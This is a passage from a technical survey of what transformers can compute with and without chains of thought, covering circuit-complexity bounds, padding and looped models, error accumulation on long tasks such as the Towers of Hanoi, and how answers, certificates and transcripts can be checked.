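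A better construction might need even fewer tokens, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few theorems rule this out. At logarithmic precision, the general bound is only that a problem outside TC0 takes more than any fixed multiple of log n tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves much stronger bounds for unique hard attention, without relying on any conjecture. The chain must grow at least in proportion to n for the parity of n bits, the median of n numbers, or the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers. For reachability, it must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. The paper gives chains that match these bounds to within a logarithmic factor. For multiplication, the matching chain uses Fourier transforms and takes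 about n·log n tokens, compared with n² for the schoolbook method.

The proof for parity fixes some input bits so that the model's answer no longer depends on the rest. With hard attention, a first round of fixing leaves each vector in the model dependent on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a constant number of further bits then determines any given token of the chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing bits in this way determines every token, including the answer, while some bits are still free. Flipping one of these free bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

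In Amiri and colleagues' experiments with up to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third running parity, but failed when it recorded fewer. This fits the bound, which allows a chain to be shorter by a constant factor.

The assumption of hard attention matters a lot here. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and a transformer with logarithmic precision and suitable weights could solve them without a chain of thought, though training struggles to find such weights for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention would allow chains that grow more slowly than the input and that training can find.

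### One long chain against many short ones

A model can write many short chains and take a majority vote instead of writing one long chain. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared the two methods on a graph made of two identical, separate pieces. The model has to identify which of two target points lies in the same piece as a starting point, so guessing is right half the time.

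A single chain of polynomial length provably solves the graph problem. On large graphs, a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length is barely better than guessing, unless TC0 contains every problem solvable in logarithmic space. A constant-depth circuit can compute each short chain, and the vote adds only a majority gate.

The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*, comes from a simpler model of computation. An algorithm starts at a given point in a graph, and each step reveals the neighbours of a point it has already found. The graph is a string of d junctions, with two paths from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l. Nothing marks the shorter path. A chain of 2ld steps reaches the end even if it picks the longer path every time. A chain of only ld steps must pick the shorter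 path every time, which with 20 junctions happens about once in a million runs. The other runs can only guess the answer, so a vote among short chains needs a number of chains that grows exponentially with d.

Whether this applies to transformers depends on whether they explore graphs in this way. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe their argument that transformers do so as heuristic, and a layer of attention can look at many links at once. Their experiments do show a similar pattern. Both a small transformer trained on the task and an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had a range of chain lengths in which they needed many more chains to make up for a small cut in length.

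### Filler tokens, extra depth and loops

Filler or pause tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, add computation but no serial steps, because their content is known in advance and the model can process them all in one pass. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, simulate a circuit using one dot for each gate and one for each wire. Two transformer layers carry out each layer of the circuit. The first copies gate values onto the wires, and the second combines them. With polynomially many dots, a transformer can compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision.

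Dots therefore let a transformer compute more, but nothing outside TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that this holds for both softmax and averaging hard attention, and at any width, provided the model has enough bits to tell positions apart. What a model can compute with dots depends on its precision and depth.

Theorems about filler reach different conclusions about parity because they make different assumptions about the transformer. Amiri and colleagues proved that no polynomial number of dots is enough under unique hard attention, while London and Kanade's result implies that a polynomial number is enough under logarithmic precision. Their experiments also had different results. London and Kanade's two-layer models learned parity with dots and apparently could not learn it without them, whereas Amiri and colleagues found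 that dots did not extend the lengths at which training succeeded.

Adding layers creates more serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language and solve graph reachability. This puts it outside TC0 if the usual conjectures hold. A fixed-depth model would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to do the same.

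Their construction shows that a 32-layer model with suitable weights can handle any regular language, including the cups task, on strings of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, the limit rises to about 440,000 symbols, more than a 256,000-token window can hold. For reachability, the limits are 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. So if an 80-layer model loses track of the cups after a few hundred shuffles, the cause is probably its weights rather than its depth.

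A model can also run the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a model with a constant number of repetitions stays in TC0, with or without dots. If the number of repetitions grows like (log n)^d, a model with polynomially many dots solves exactly the problems that threshold circuits of that depth can solve, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). Together, the problems for all values of d form the class NC, which contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows like a power of log n.

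If NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, loops of this kind can't replace a polynomial-length chain. The loops are much faster, though, because each repetition works on all positions at once. They also leave no written record of the intermediate results.

### Realistic precision and summarised chains

Real models use softmax attention and 16-bit numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing-machine construction doesn't cover. Softmax comes close to hard attention when the highest score is much higher than the rest. In their construction, that gap shrinks as the text gets longer, so the weights would have to grow.

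Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the problem with a model whose internal values are nearly all −1, 0 or 1, so moderate weights are enough to keep the lead large. To stop errors building up inside the model, extra feed-forward steps correct any value that has drifted by up to a quarter. By their calculation, the 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens, while rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

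In exchange, the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model of a given size works only up to a certain number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether this growth is necessary. They know of one 2026 result in which a softmax transformer of fixed size simulates any Turing machine, but its chain of thought is exponentially longer than the computation and its precision has to grow with the running time.

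They also studied chains that the model summarises from time to time. In the simulation, each summary records the tape's contents, the machine's state and the head's position. The model then discards everything else and continues from the summary. The text it has to keep in view is proportional to the computation's memory use rather than its running time, but the total number of tokens is still proportional to running time.

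To see whether training would find such solutions, Brösamle and Eckstein taught small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. A six-layer model learned the task well with summaries, but a model of the same size without them did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, as the new theory suggests, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each.

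This work closes most of the gap in attention and precision, but its theorems concern what transformers can express rather than what they can learn. The Sudoku models learned a single algorithm from 20 billion tokens of worked examples. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that their theorem about regular languages overestimates what training achieves.

### Problems that need more than polynomial time

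Summaries let a chain of thought run longer than the context window, but they don't reduce the number of steps a problem needs. Some problems provably take exponential time, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalised to an n × n board. No chain of polynomial length can solve every case of such a problem, and no other computer can do so in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, the same is true of finding large groups of mutual friends.

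Even a chain of polynomial length can be far too long to be practical. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for reachability takes on the order of n² tokens, and every one has to be right, which is hard for trained models over long chains. For n = 256,000, that is about 65 billion tokens, which would take a model about 20 years to write at 100 tokens a second.

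## Do trained models fail where the theory says they should?

If trained models failed mainly because of limits on what transformers can express, they would fail at the tasks the theorems rule out and succeed at most others.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass with what trained models did. Two of the theories are the AC0 and TC0 bounds. The others are based on different descriptions of a transformer, for example as a program that can only count symbols. For each theory, they worked out whether each of 19 tasks should be easy or hard, and proved new results where the literature had no answer. The tasks include parity, majority, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching nested brackets and graph reachability.

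They then ran three experiments. In the "fresh inputs" experiment, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of a single length, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same length. In the "longer inputs" experiment, they trained on inputs of length up to 32 and tested on inputs of length up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position. In the "pretrained models" experiment, they gave five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the tasks on inputs of length up to 128, with reasoning switched off.

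A model counted as solving a task at a given length if it scored at least 90% on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is the score from always giving the best single answer. For a balanced yes-or-no question, that means at least 95% of answers were right. The grading was generous because only one of five runs had to succeed. A task counted as easy if any model solved it at the greatest length tested, and as hard otherwise.

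The table shows how many outcomes matched each theory's predictions. The bottom row gives the score of a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | What makes a task easy | Fresh inputs (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | A machine with finitely many states can do it without counting in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
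| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates can do it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts the symbols so far can do it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Many machines with small memories can do it in a few rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Wherever the text is cut, the second part needs only a few bits and tokens from the first | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Flipping one input bit seldom changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
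| (Every task is hard) | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

None of the seven theories explains the whole pattern, and for pretrained models the crude rule predicts better than any of them. Predictions of hardness were right much more often than predictions of ease. With fresh inputs, 34 of the 40 predictions of hardness came true, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions of ease.

The TC0 theorem is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out tasks inside TC0, but it doesn't show that transformers can do them either. Altabaa and colleagues count these tasks as predicted easy because they want to test how well each theory predicts what models learn. TC0 is a poor predictor because 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy under it, and small models learned only eight of those.

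The two tasks outside TC0, if the usual conjectures hold, are reachability with one-way links and with two-way links. The models failed at both, but this is weak support for the theorem. They already failed on graphs with eight points, which are far too small for an asymptotic theorem to explain the failure. They also failed to learn to tell whether a single given link was on the list, and a model that can't do that is unlikely to follow a chain of links, even if it has enough depth to do so.

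### Failures on tasks that a transformer can express

Altabaa and colleagues made the single-link task learnable without changing the architecture. Besides marking the final answer, they added training feedback on whether each link on the list was the one in question. Small models then solved the task at every length except 128, where the best run scored 87%. The researchers had also moved the question ahead of the list, so the improvement might not come from the extra feedback alone.

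Binary addition is similar. It lies in AC0, the smaller of the two circuit classes, yet small models learned it only for short numbers. Accuracy on longer numbers rose with more training data and varied widely from run to run, which suggests that the right weights are hard to find in training. Other researchers have succeeded with addition by changing how the model encodes positions.

Another task tests chains of lookups. The model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol just after it, and repeats this k times. Small models learned one such hop, and 5 of the 27 combinations of size and position encoding also handled longer inputs. The models succeeded with two hops only on inputs of length 8 and never succeeded with three, although a transformer can express any fixed number of hops.

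Some predictions of hardness were wrong because the theory left out something real attention does. Majority is outside AC0, and theories that assume hard attention predict that transformers can't compute it. But small models with ordinary softmax attention learned it and still worked on inputs eight times longer than any they were trained on. C-RASP has the best record of prediction for small models, but it can't represent attention that depends on a token's content, so it wrongly predicts that simple lookups are hard. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for one family of lookup tasks, a C-RASP program must grow exponentially with the size of the key, while a single softmax attention head only has to grow in proportion to it.

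### Why parity is hard to learn

The small models did not learn parity even for eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times. Even on those training examples, accuracy was only 49.7% to 59.1% across the five runs.

A transformer can compute the parity of eight bits, so expressivity can't explain the failure. Attention can average the bits, which gives the number of 1s, and a feed-forward step can store the right answer for each of the nine possible counts. AC0, Star-free and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard because no single set of weights would work at every length. For eight bits, suitable weights exist, but training didn't find them.

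Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation in 2024, based on a measure called average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function f of n bits, it is the average, over all strings x, of the number of positions where flipping one bit changes f(x):

as(f) = E[ number of positions i with f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For majority, a flip changes the answer only when the vote is very close, and the average sensitivity grows like the square root of n. At n = 256, the average sensitivity is 256 for parity and about 13 for majority. A function that depends on only k of the bits has an average sensitivity of at most k.

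High sensitivity makes training difficult because changing one bit of a long input moves the model's final vector only slightly, as Hahn showed in 2020. For every flip to change the answer, the weights must magnify these tiny differences, and then a small change to the weights also changes many answers. Hahn and Rofin showed that the good settings for such a function are isolated and sharp, meaning that the error rises steeply around them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the error, and is unlikely to find these settings.

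Sensitivity is the only one of the seven theories that concerns learnability, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that it comes closest to the real reason models fail on parity. But it applies only to functions of random bits with yes-or-no answers, and low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a task is learnable. Small models learned the parity of two or three hidden positions that stayed the same in every example, but not the parity of two or three positions named in the prompt, although the two tasks have equally low sensitivity.

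### Pretrained models with reasoning off and on

With reasoning off, the five language models reliably solved only two kinds of task up to length 128: checking whether every bit is a 1, and checking whether a given link is on a list. They failed at majority and at looking up the symbol in a numbered position, though much smaller transformers had learned both. The architecture's limits on expressivity therefore can't explain these failures. Altabaa and colleagues point instead to how the models split text into tokens, their training data, and the effects of learning many tasks at once.

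GPT-5 was the only model also tested with reasoning on, at medium effort. With reasoning, it solved most tasks up to length 128, including parity, majority and reachability. The exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition, and checking whether three numbered positions all hold a 1. Some of these failures involved producing the output. The bracket task required the model to list every legal next symbol after each point in the string, and on binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers, depending on the format, ran out of tokens.

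As expected from the theorems, a chain of thought helped with parity and reachability. But it also helped with majority, which a single pass can compute, so a gain on a task doesn't prove that the task is beyond a single pass.

### Serial depth in ordinary benchmarks

The same caution applies to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), which tested three open models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks. It compared their accuracy when they had to answer almost at once with their accuracy when they could write up to 2,048 tokens first. Writing out steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 40% to 94% on GSM8K. On multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. Within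 a single benchmark, direct answers also became less accurate as problems needed more steps in sequence, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level.

A chain of thought raised the largest model's accuracy on short programming tasks by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29.

Kurtulush took the idea of a serial-depth bottleneck from Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about composing functions, but acknowledges that the study's prompts are too short for the theorem to apply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of at least about 10^(10^34) tokens. Kurtulush also labels the mathematics problems "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P, and the multiple-choice questions "TC0". These labels are only an analogy, since a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. When another language model judged the same questions, it agreed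 with Kurtulush's more detailed labels only slightly more often than chance.

The study shows that these models rely on writing to carry out sequences of calculations, but not that they have too few layers. Eight short calculations would probably fit into 28 layers with the right weights, but training directly on final answers may not find those weights. In the paper that introduced GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to give only the answer had an accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its steps.

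### A thousand steps at 99.9%

A written chain of thought helps only if its steps are correct. Suppose a model gets each step correct with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Then all t steps are correct with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The probability of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

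| Accuracy per step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting the per-step error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible chain ten times longer. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it makes a chain of 1,000 steps likely to succeed instead of likely to fail.

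The proofs about expressivity don't include this limit on reliability. The transformer that simulates a Turing machine makes no errors, so p is 1 and the chain can be any length. A trained model's p depends on its weights, not on a complexity class. If p stays below 1 and nobody corrects the errors, a model will eventually fail at any long task, even one as simple as copying a list.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this kind of failure with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even the best model in the main test (32 billion parameters) had less than a 50% chance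 of completing 15 turns without an error.

A constant error rate would produce a slower decline, so the researchers looked for the cause by editing the record of earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as they raised the share of wrong answers. Larger models didn't resist this effect, but models trained to reason before answering did, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

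Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, models with up to a trillion parameters could sum at most about six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 summed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

Adding up a list of numbers is in TC0, so a wide enough model with the right weights could do it in one pass. Models that fail after six numbers are failing well before the limit the theory sets. Sinha and colleagues state that their results describe current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

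### The deterministic horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the opposite claim, that the architecture itself limits how many exact steps a model can track. Their main test is a puzzle with 8, 12 or 16 items in a row. The model must list swaps of neighbouring items that turn one order into another. The puzzle's difficulty, or depth, is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning, solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. Across twelve models, it lay between 19 and 31.

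They fitted the decline with an error rate that grows as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, the error rate at step i is 0.02 + 0.001i, so the probability of making no error in d steps is about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²). This probability falls to 50% at a depth of about 22.

Guo and colleagues tested whether several interventions could move the horizon, using puzzles deeper than 20. Encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Telling the model the right number of swaps added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length added 0.9 points. When the models could call a search program that solves the puzzle exactly, they got 76% to 94% right, compared with 17% to 42% unaided.

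These measurements show that the tested models are unreliable at the puzzle and should use a solver. The case for an architectural ceiling is much weaker. The paper contains a theorem that limits how many states one attention layer can distinguish, but the limit for GPT-4o is about 2^18,425, and 16 items have only about 2^44 arrangements. Guo and colleagues agree that this capacity isn't what limits the models. They suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows, and describe the link between this idea and the theorem as an open problem. Their rule that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width is based on four models, and a rule using parameter count fits equally well.

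Two other results also count against a general ceiling. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues studied were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were right, and the small transformers of He and colleagues tracked 128 shuffles of five cups. Running totals and five cups are easier to track than 16 items, so neither result shows whether models can solve the puzzle. But the limits on expressivity don't rule it out either. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works and uses the fewest possible swaps. A model that wrote out all 16 items after each of 60 swaps would need only about a thousand tokens, plus punctuation.

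The remaining evidence is the fine-tuning result, which comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues write that it would take larger models and datasets to distinguish a capacity limit from a shortage of data. Guo's doctoral thesis of the same title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), nevertheless claims to prove that past the horizon "no amount of training moves" the ceiling, whatever the sample size or training objective. The published experiments can't support such a general claim, and it is less plausible now that models can complete longer tasks than before.

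### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument about similar failures. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Each model did well up to a certain size, and then its accuracy dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, began to fail at eight disks, which take 255 moves.

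More surprisingly, the models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. It was also surprising that accuracy didn't improve when the prompt contained a complete algorithm for the solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. One of the other puzzles, a river crossing in a boat with three seats, has no solution for six or more pairs of people, but the graders marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Towers of Hanoi answers short because complete lists of moves are so long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead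 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

The point about the river crossing is decisive, but the one about length is only partly right. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying it out. The recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write it correctly and still make a mistake on the two-hundredth move.

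*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that it never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is evidence that output length is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out error accumulation, because one wrong move at any stage still spoiled the attempt.

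Accumulated errors alone can produce much of the apparent collapse, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model got 99.7% of moves right and never corrected a mistake, it would solve the puzzle 68% of the time with seven disks, 46% with eight, 22% with nine and 5% with ten. A graph of success rate against number of disks would show a steep drop, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

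Expressivity theory does not predict this failure. To find which disk to move, a model can write the move's number in binary, count the zeros at the end, and add one. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. A similarly simple rule gives the direction, and a model with a chain of thought could apply both rules to every move.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with 10. If only the number of moves mattered, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. The model must have handled the larger puzzle differently, perhaps by taking shortcuts because the full answer would be long, as Lawsen suggests. That would be behavior it learned in training.

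Success also depended more on the puzzle than on the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues think the models may have seen few larger river crossings in training because these are rare on the web. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats, in up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

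## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Finding a sequence of moves that gets five pairs of people across a river in a three-seat boat is hard for a language model, but checking a sequence only requires confirming that each move is legal. If checking were always this much easier, a model could fail at a problem and still notice that it had failed. How much easier checking is depends on what the checker receives along with the answer.

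An answer may come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check, such as a route proving that two towns are connected. It may come with a transcript, a written record of every step of the computation that produced it. Or it may be a bare answer, such as "yes" or "cup 3", with nothing to support it.

### Certificates

A proposed route through 1,000 junctions on a map with 5,000 one-way roads is valid if it starts and ends in the right places and each of its 999 steps is a road on the map. A circuit can compare every step with every road at once, in about five million comparisons. For each step, an OR gate outputs 1 if any road matches, and a single AND gate combines the 999 results. A longer route needs more gates but no more depth, so this check is in AC0. Finding a route is the reachability problem, which is outside TC0 unless TC0 = NL.

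The same plan works whenever a certificate splits into many small conditions. To check a map coloured with three colours, the circuit tests each pair of neighbouring countries. To check a solution to a 3-SAT problem, it tests whether each clause, such as "x or not y or z", contains a true term. Finding such a colouring or solution is NP-complete, yet checking one takes only a few levels of gates. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013), in *Small Depth Proof Systems*, point out that AC0 circuits can check certificates for everything in NP, although they can't even compute parity. (If a formula has many levels of nesting, the certificate must also give the value of each part.)

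Some negative claims have certificates too. A set of junctions proves that no route leads from A to B if it contains A but not B and no road leads out of it. The circuit tests each road separately.

A transformer can check a route with attention. Each position checks whether a road connects the previous junction to its own and sets a flag if there is none. The last position averages the flags. One bad step in 1,000 gives an average of 1/1,000, which logarithmic precision can distinguish from zero. The two tasks that Altabaa and colleagues' language models solved reliably with reasoning off were looking up a link on a list and testing whether every bit is a 1. Checking a route combines these tasks, though a model that can do each separately may still fail to do them together.

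### When the valid steps are known

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, apply this argument to reasoning. Like Peng and colleagues, they treat a chain of deductions as a route through a graph. They prove that checking a proposed chain is in TC0, but that constructing one is in TC0 only if TC0 = NL. If a step may need several earlier conclusions at once, constructing a chain is in TC0 only if TC0 = P.

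The paper also wrongly claims that finding a simple route is beyond TC1, the threshold circuits of logarithmic depth, unless NL = TC1. TC1 is known to contain NL, and Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers of logarithmic depth can find such routes. The conclusion about a fixed number of layers still holds if TC0 ≠ NL.

The theorem assumes that the checker already knows which steps are valid, either because the prompt lists them or because the model learned them in training. Usually neither is true when a model solves a mathematics problem or argues a legal case. The checker then has to work out whether each step is valid, and how hard that is depends on the size of the step. In a formal proof system, every step must match one of a few patterns, so the checker can judge all the steps in parallel in one pass. But if a step reads "after these 500 shuffles, the ball is under cup 3", checking it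 requires solving the whole shell game.

Storing the valid steps in the weights causes a different problem, because training may leave a false step among them. The same model may then use that step when it writes a chain and approve it when it checks one. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure of learnability. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments with small models, the best judge of a model's answers was usually a different model.

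### Transcripts

A transcript makes the shell game easy to check. Suppose a model has written down the arrangement of the cups after each of 40,000 shuffles. The checker can test each shuffle separately by looking up whether it turns the arrangement before it into the arrangement after it. The lookup table has the same 14,400 entries that the model needed to write a single step. All 40,000 tests can run in parallel, and an AND gate combines their results.

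In the four-shuffle example, the correct record is EABCD, ACEDB, CEDBA, DCAEB. If a model makes a mistake at the third shuffle and writes CEDAB, then applies the last shuffle correctly to that, it ends with DCBEA. Only the third of the four tests fails, which shows where the mistake is.

*Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) shows that an even weaker kind of circuit, NC0, is enough if it turns a proof into the statement it proves instead of checking the proof. An NC0 circuit has constant depth and at most two inputs per gate, so each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The paper's circuit takes a list of arrangements and outputs the shuffles that lead from each one to the next. For any list, these shuffles form a game whose result the list proves. Whether a problem has proofs of this kind depends surprisingly little on how hard it is to solve.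 At least one NP-complete problem has them, but majority doesn't. Krebs and colleagues found them for the claim that no route exists between two points, and left open whether they exist for the claim that one does.

The method for the cups extends to any computation. Write out the complete state of a Turing machine after each step as a row of cells, with the machine's internal state marked in the cell under the head. The result is a table called a tableau, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin made famous in the early 1970s with their proofs that satisfiability and similar problems are NP-complete. Since the head changes one cell at a time and moves at most one place, the content of any cell depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above. A checker therefore has three things to test:

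1. The first row contains the right input.
2. Every later cell agrees with the three cells above it.
3. The last row contains the claimed answer.

Each test involves only a few cells of the tableau, so an AC0 circuit can run all the tests at once. If the computation takes polynomial time, the tableau has polynomial size. For a problem in NP, the first row also contains the certificate. Beyersdorff and colleagues describe a version of this argument as folklore.

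A tableau for a run of t steps can have about t² entries, though, because the run can use up to about t cells of tape. A window of 256,000 tokens therefore holds a run of only about 500 steps. The chain of thought in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is much shorter because it records only the changes. One pass can check that too, but it has to add up the moves to locate the head, which takes TC0 instead of AC0.

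A model can also check its own chain without any special construction. A transformer that generates text computes a prediction at every position of its input, so one pass over a finished chain is enough to compare each token with the one the model would have chosen. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that this parallel test needs only the depth of one pass plus an AND gate. The proof that very short chains add little power relies on the same test.

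A second reading catches slips from random sampling and steps that someone else has altered. It doesn't catch errors that the weights produce reliably. If a model always writes the wrong arrangement after a certain shuffle, its prediction on the second reading will be wrong in the same way. A correct transcript may also record the wrong program. It proves that a certain computation gave a certain output, but not that this computation answers the question.

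### Bare answers

For a yes-or-no question, judging a bare answer is exactly as hard as finding it. A checker that can always tell whether a bare answer is correct can solve the problem by checking the answer "yes". The correct answer is yes if the checker accepts and no if it rejects.

The argument works for any answer that has few possible values. The shell game has 120 possible final arrangements, so 120 copies of the checker could test them all in parallel, and the copy that accepts would identify the correct one. One pass therefore can't reliably check a claimed final arrangement at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

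When answers are long, there are too many candidates to try, but a proposed answer can be checkable without any further information. Multiplication is in TC0, so a suitable model can confirm in one pass that two 300-digit numbers multiply to a given 600-digit number. Nobody has published a fast way to find such factors on an ordinary computer.

A weaker check may still catch some wrong answers. Every shuffle of the cups is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Counting the odd shuffles shows whether the final arrangement must be even or odd, and this count is only a parity problem, which lies in TC0. One pass can therefore reject 60 of the 119 wrong arrangements. (In the version that He and colleagues used, with 60 permutations, all the shuffles are even, so this check catches nothing.)

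If a user asks "Is that right?" and allows only a one-word reply, the difficulty of checking depends on what is already in the conversation. The model can check its working if it wrote it out, but if it gave only a short answer, it faces the original question again. If it can write a longer reply, it can solve the problem a second time, but this takes as many steps as the first time and helps only if it doesn't repeat its earlier mistakes.

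### "This is the shortest tour"

Even a long answer can leave part of a claim unsupported. Suppose a model plans a round trip through 20 cities and claims that it is 3,000 kilometres long. One pass can check this by adding up the distances. If the model also claims that no other round trip through those cities is shorter, that claim covers about 6 × 10^16 possible trips.

A shorter tour would be a certificate that the claim "this tour is the shortest" is false. But nobody knows a type of short certificate that exists for every true claim of this form. Checking such claims is one of the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short certificates. If its yes-answers always had short certificates too, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved. Krebs and colleagues make the same point about another coNP-complete problem, deciding whether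 a logical formula is true under every assignment. Particular tours may still have short proofs that they are optimal.

The shortest route between two towns is much easier to certify. Each junction has a label giving its distance from the start. The checker tests that the label at the end of every road is no greater than the label at its beginning plus the road's length. If every road passes, no route can be shorter than the label at the destination. If the two values are also equal for every road on the proposed route, that route's length equals the destination's label, so it must be the shortest. Each test uses only one road and the labels at its two ends, so one pass can do them all.

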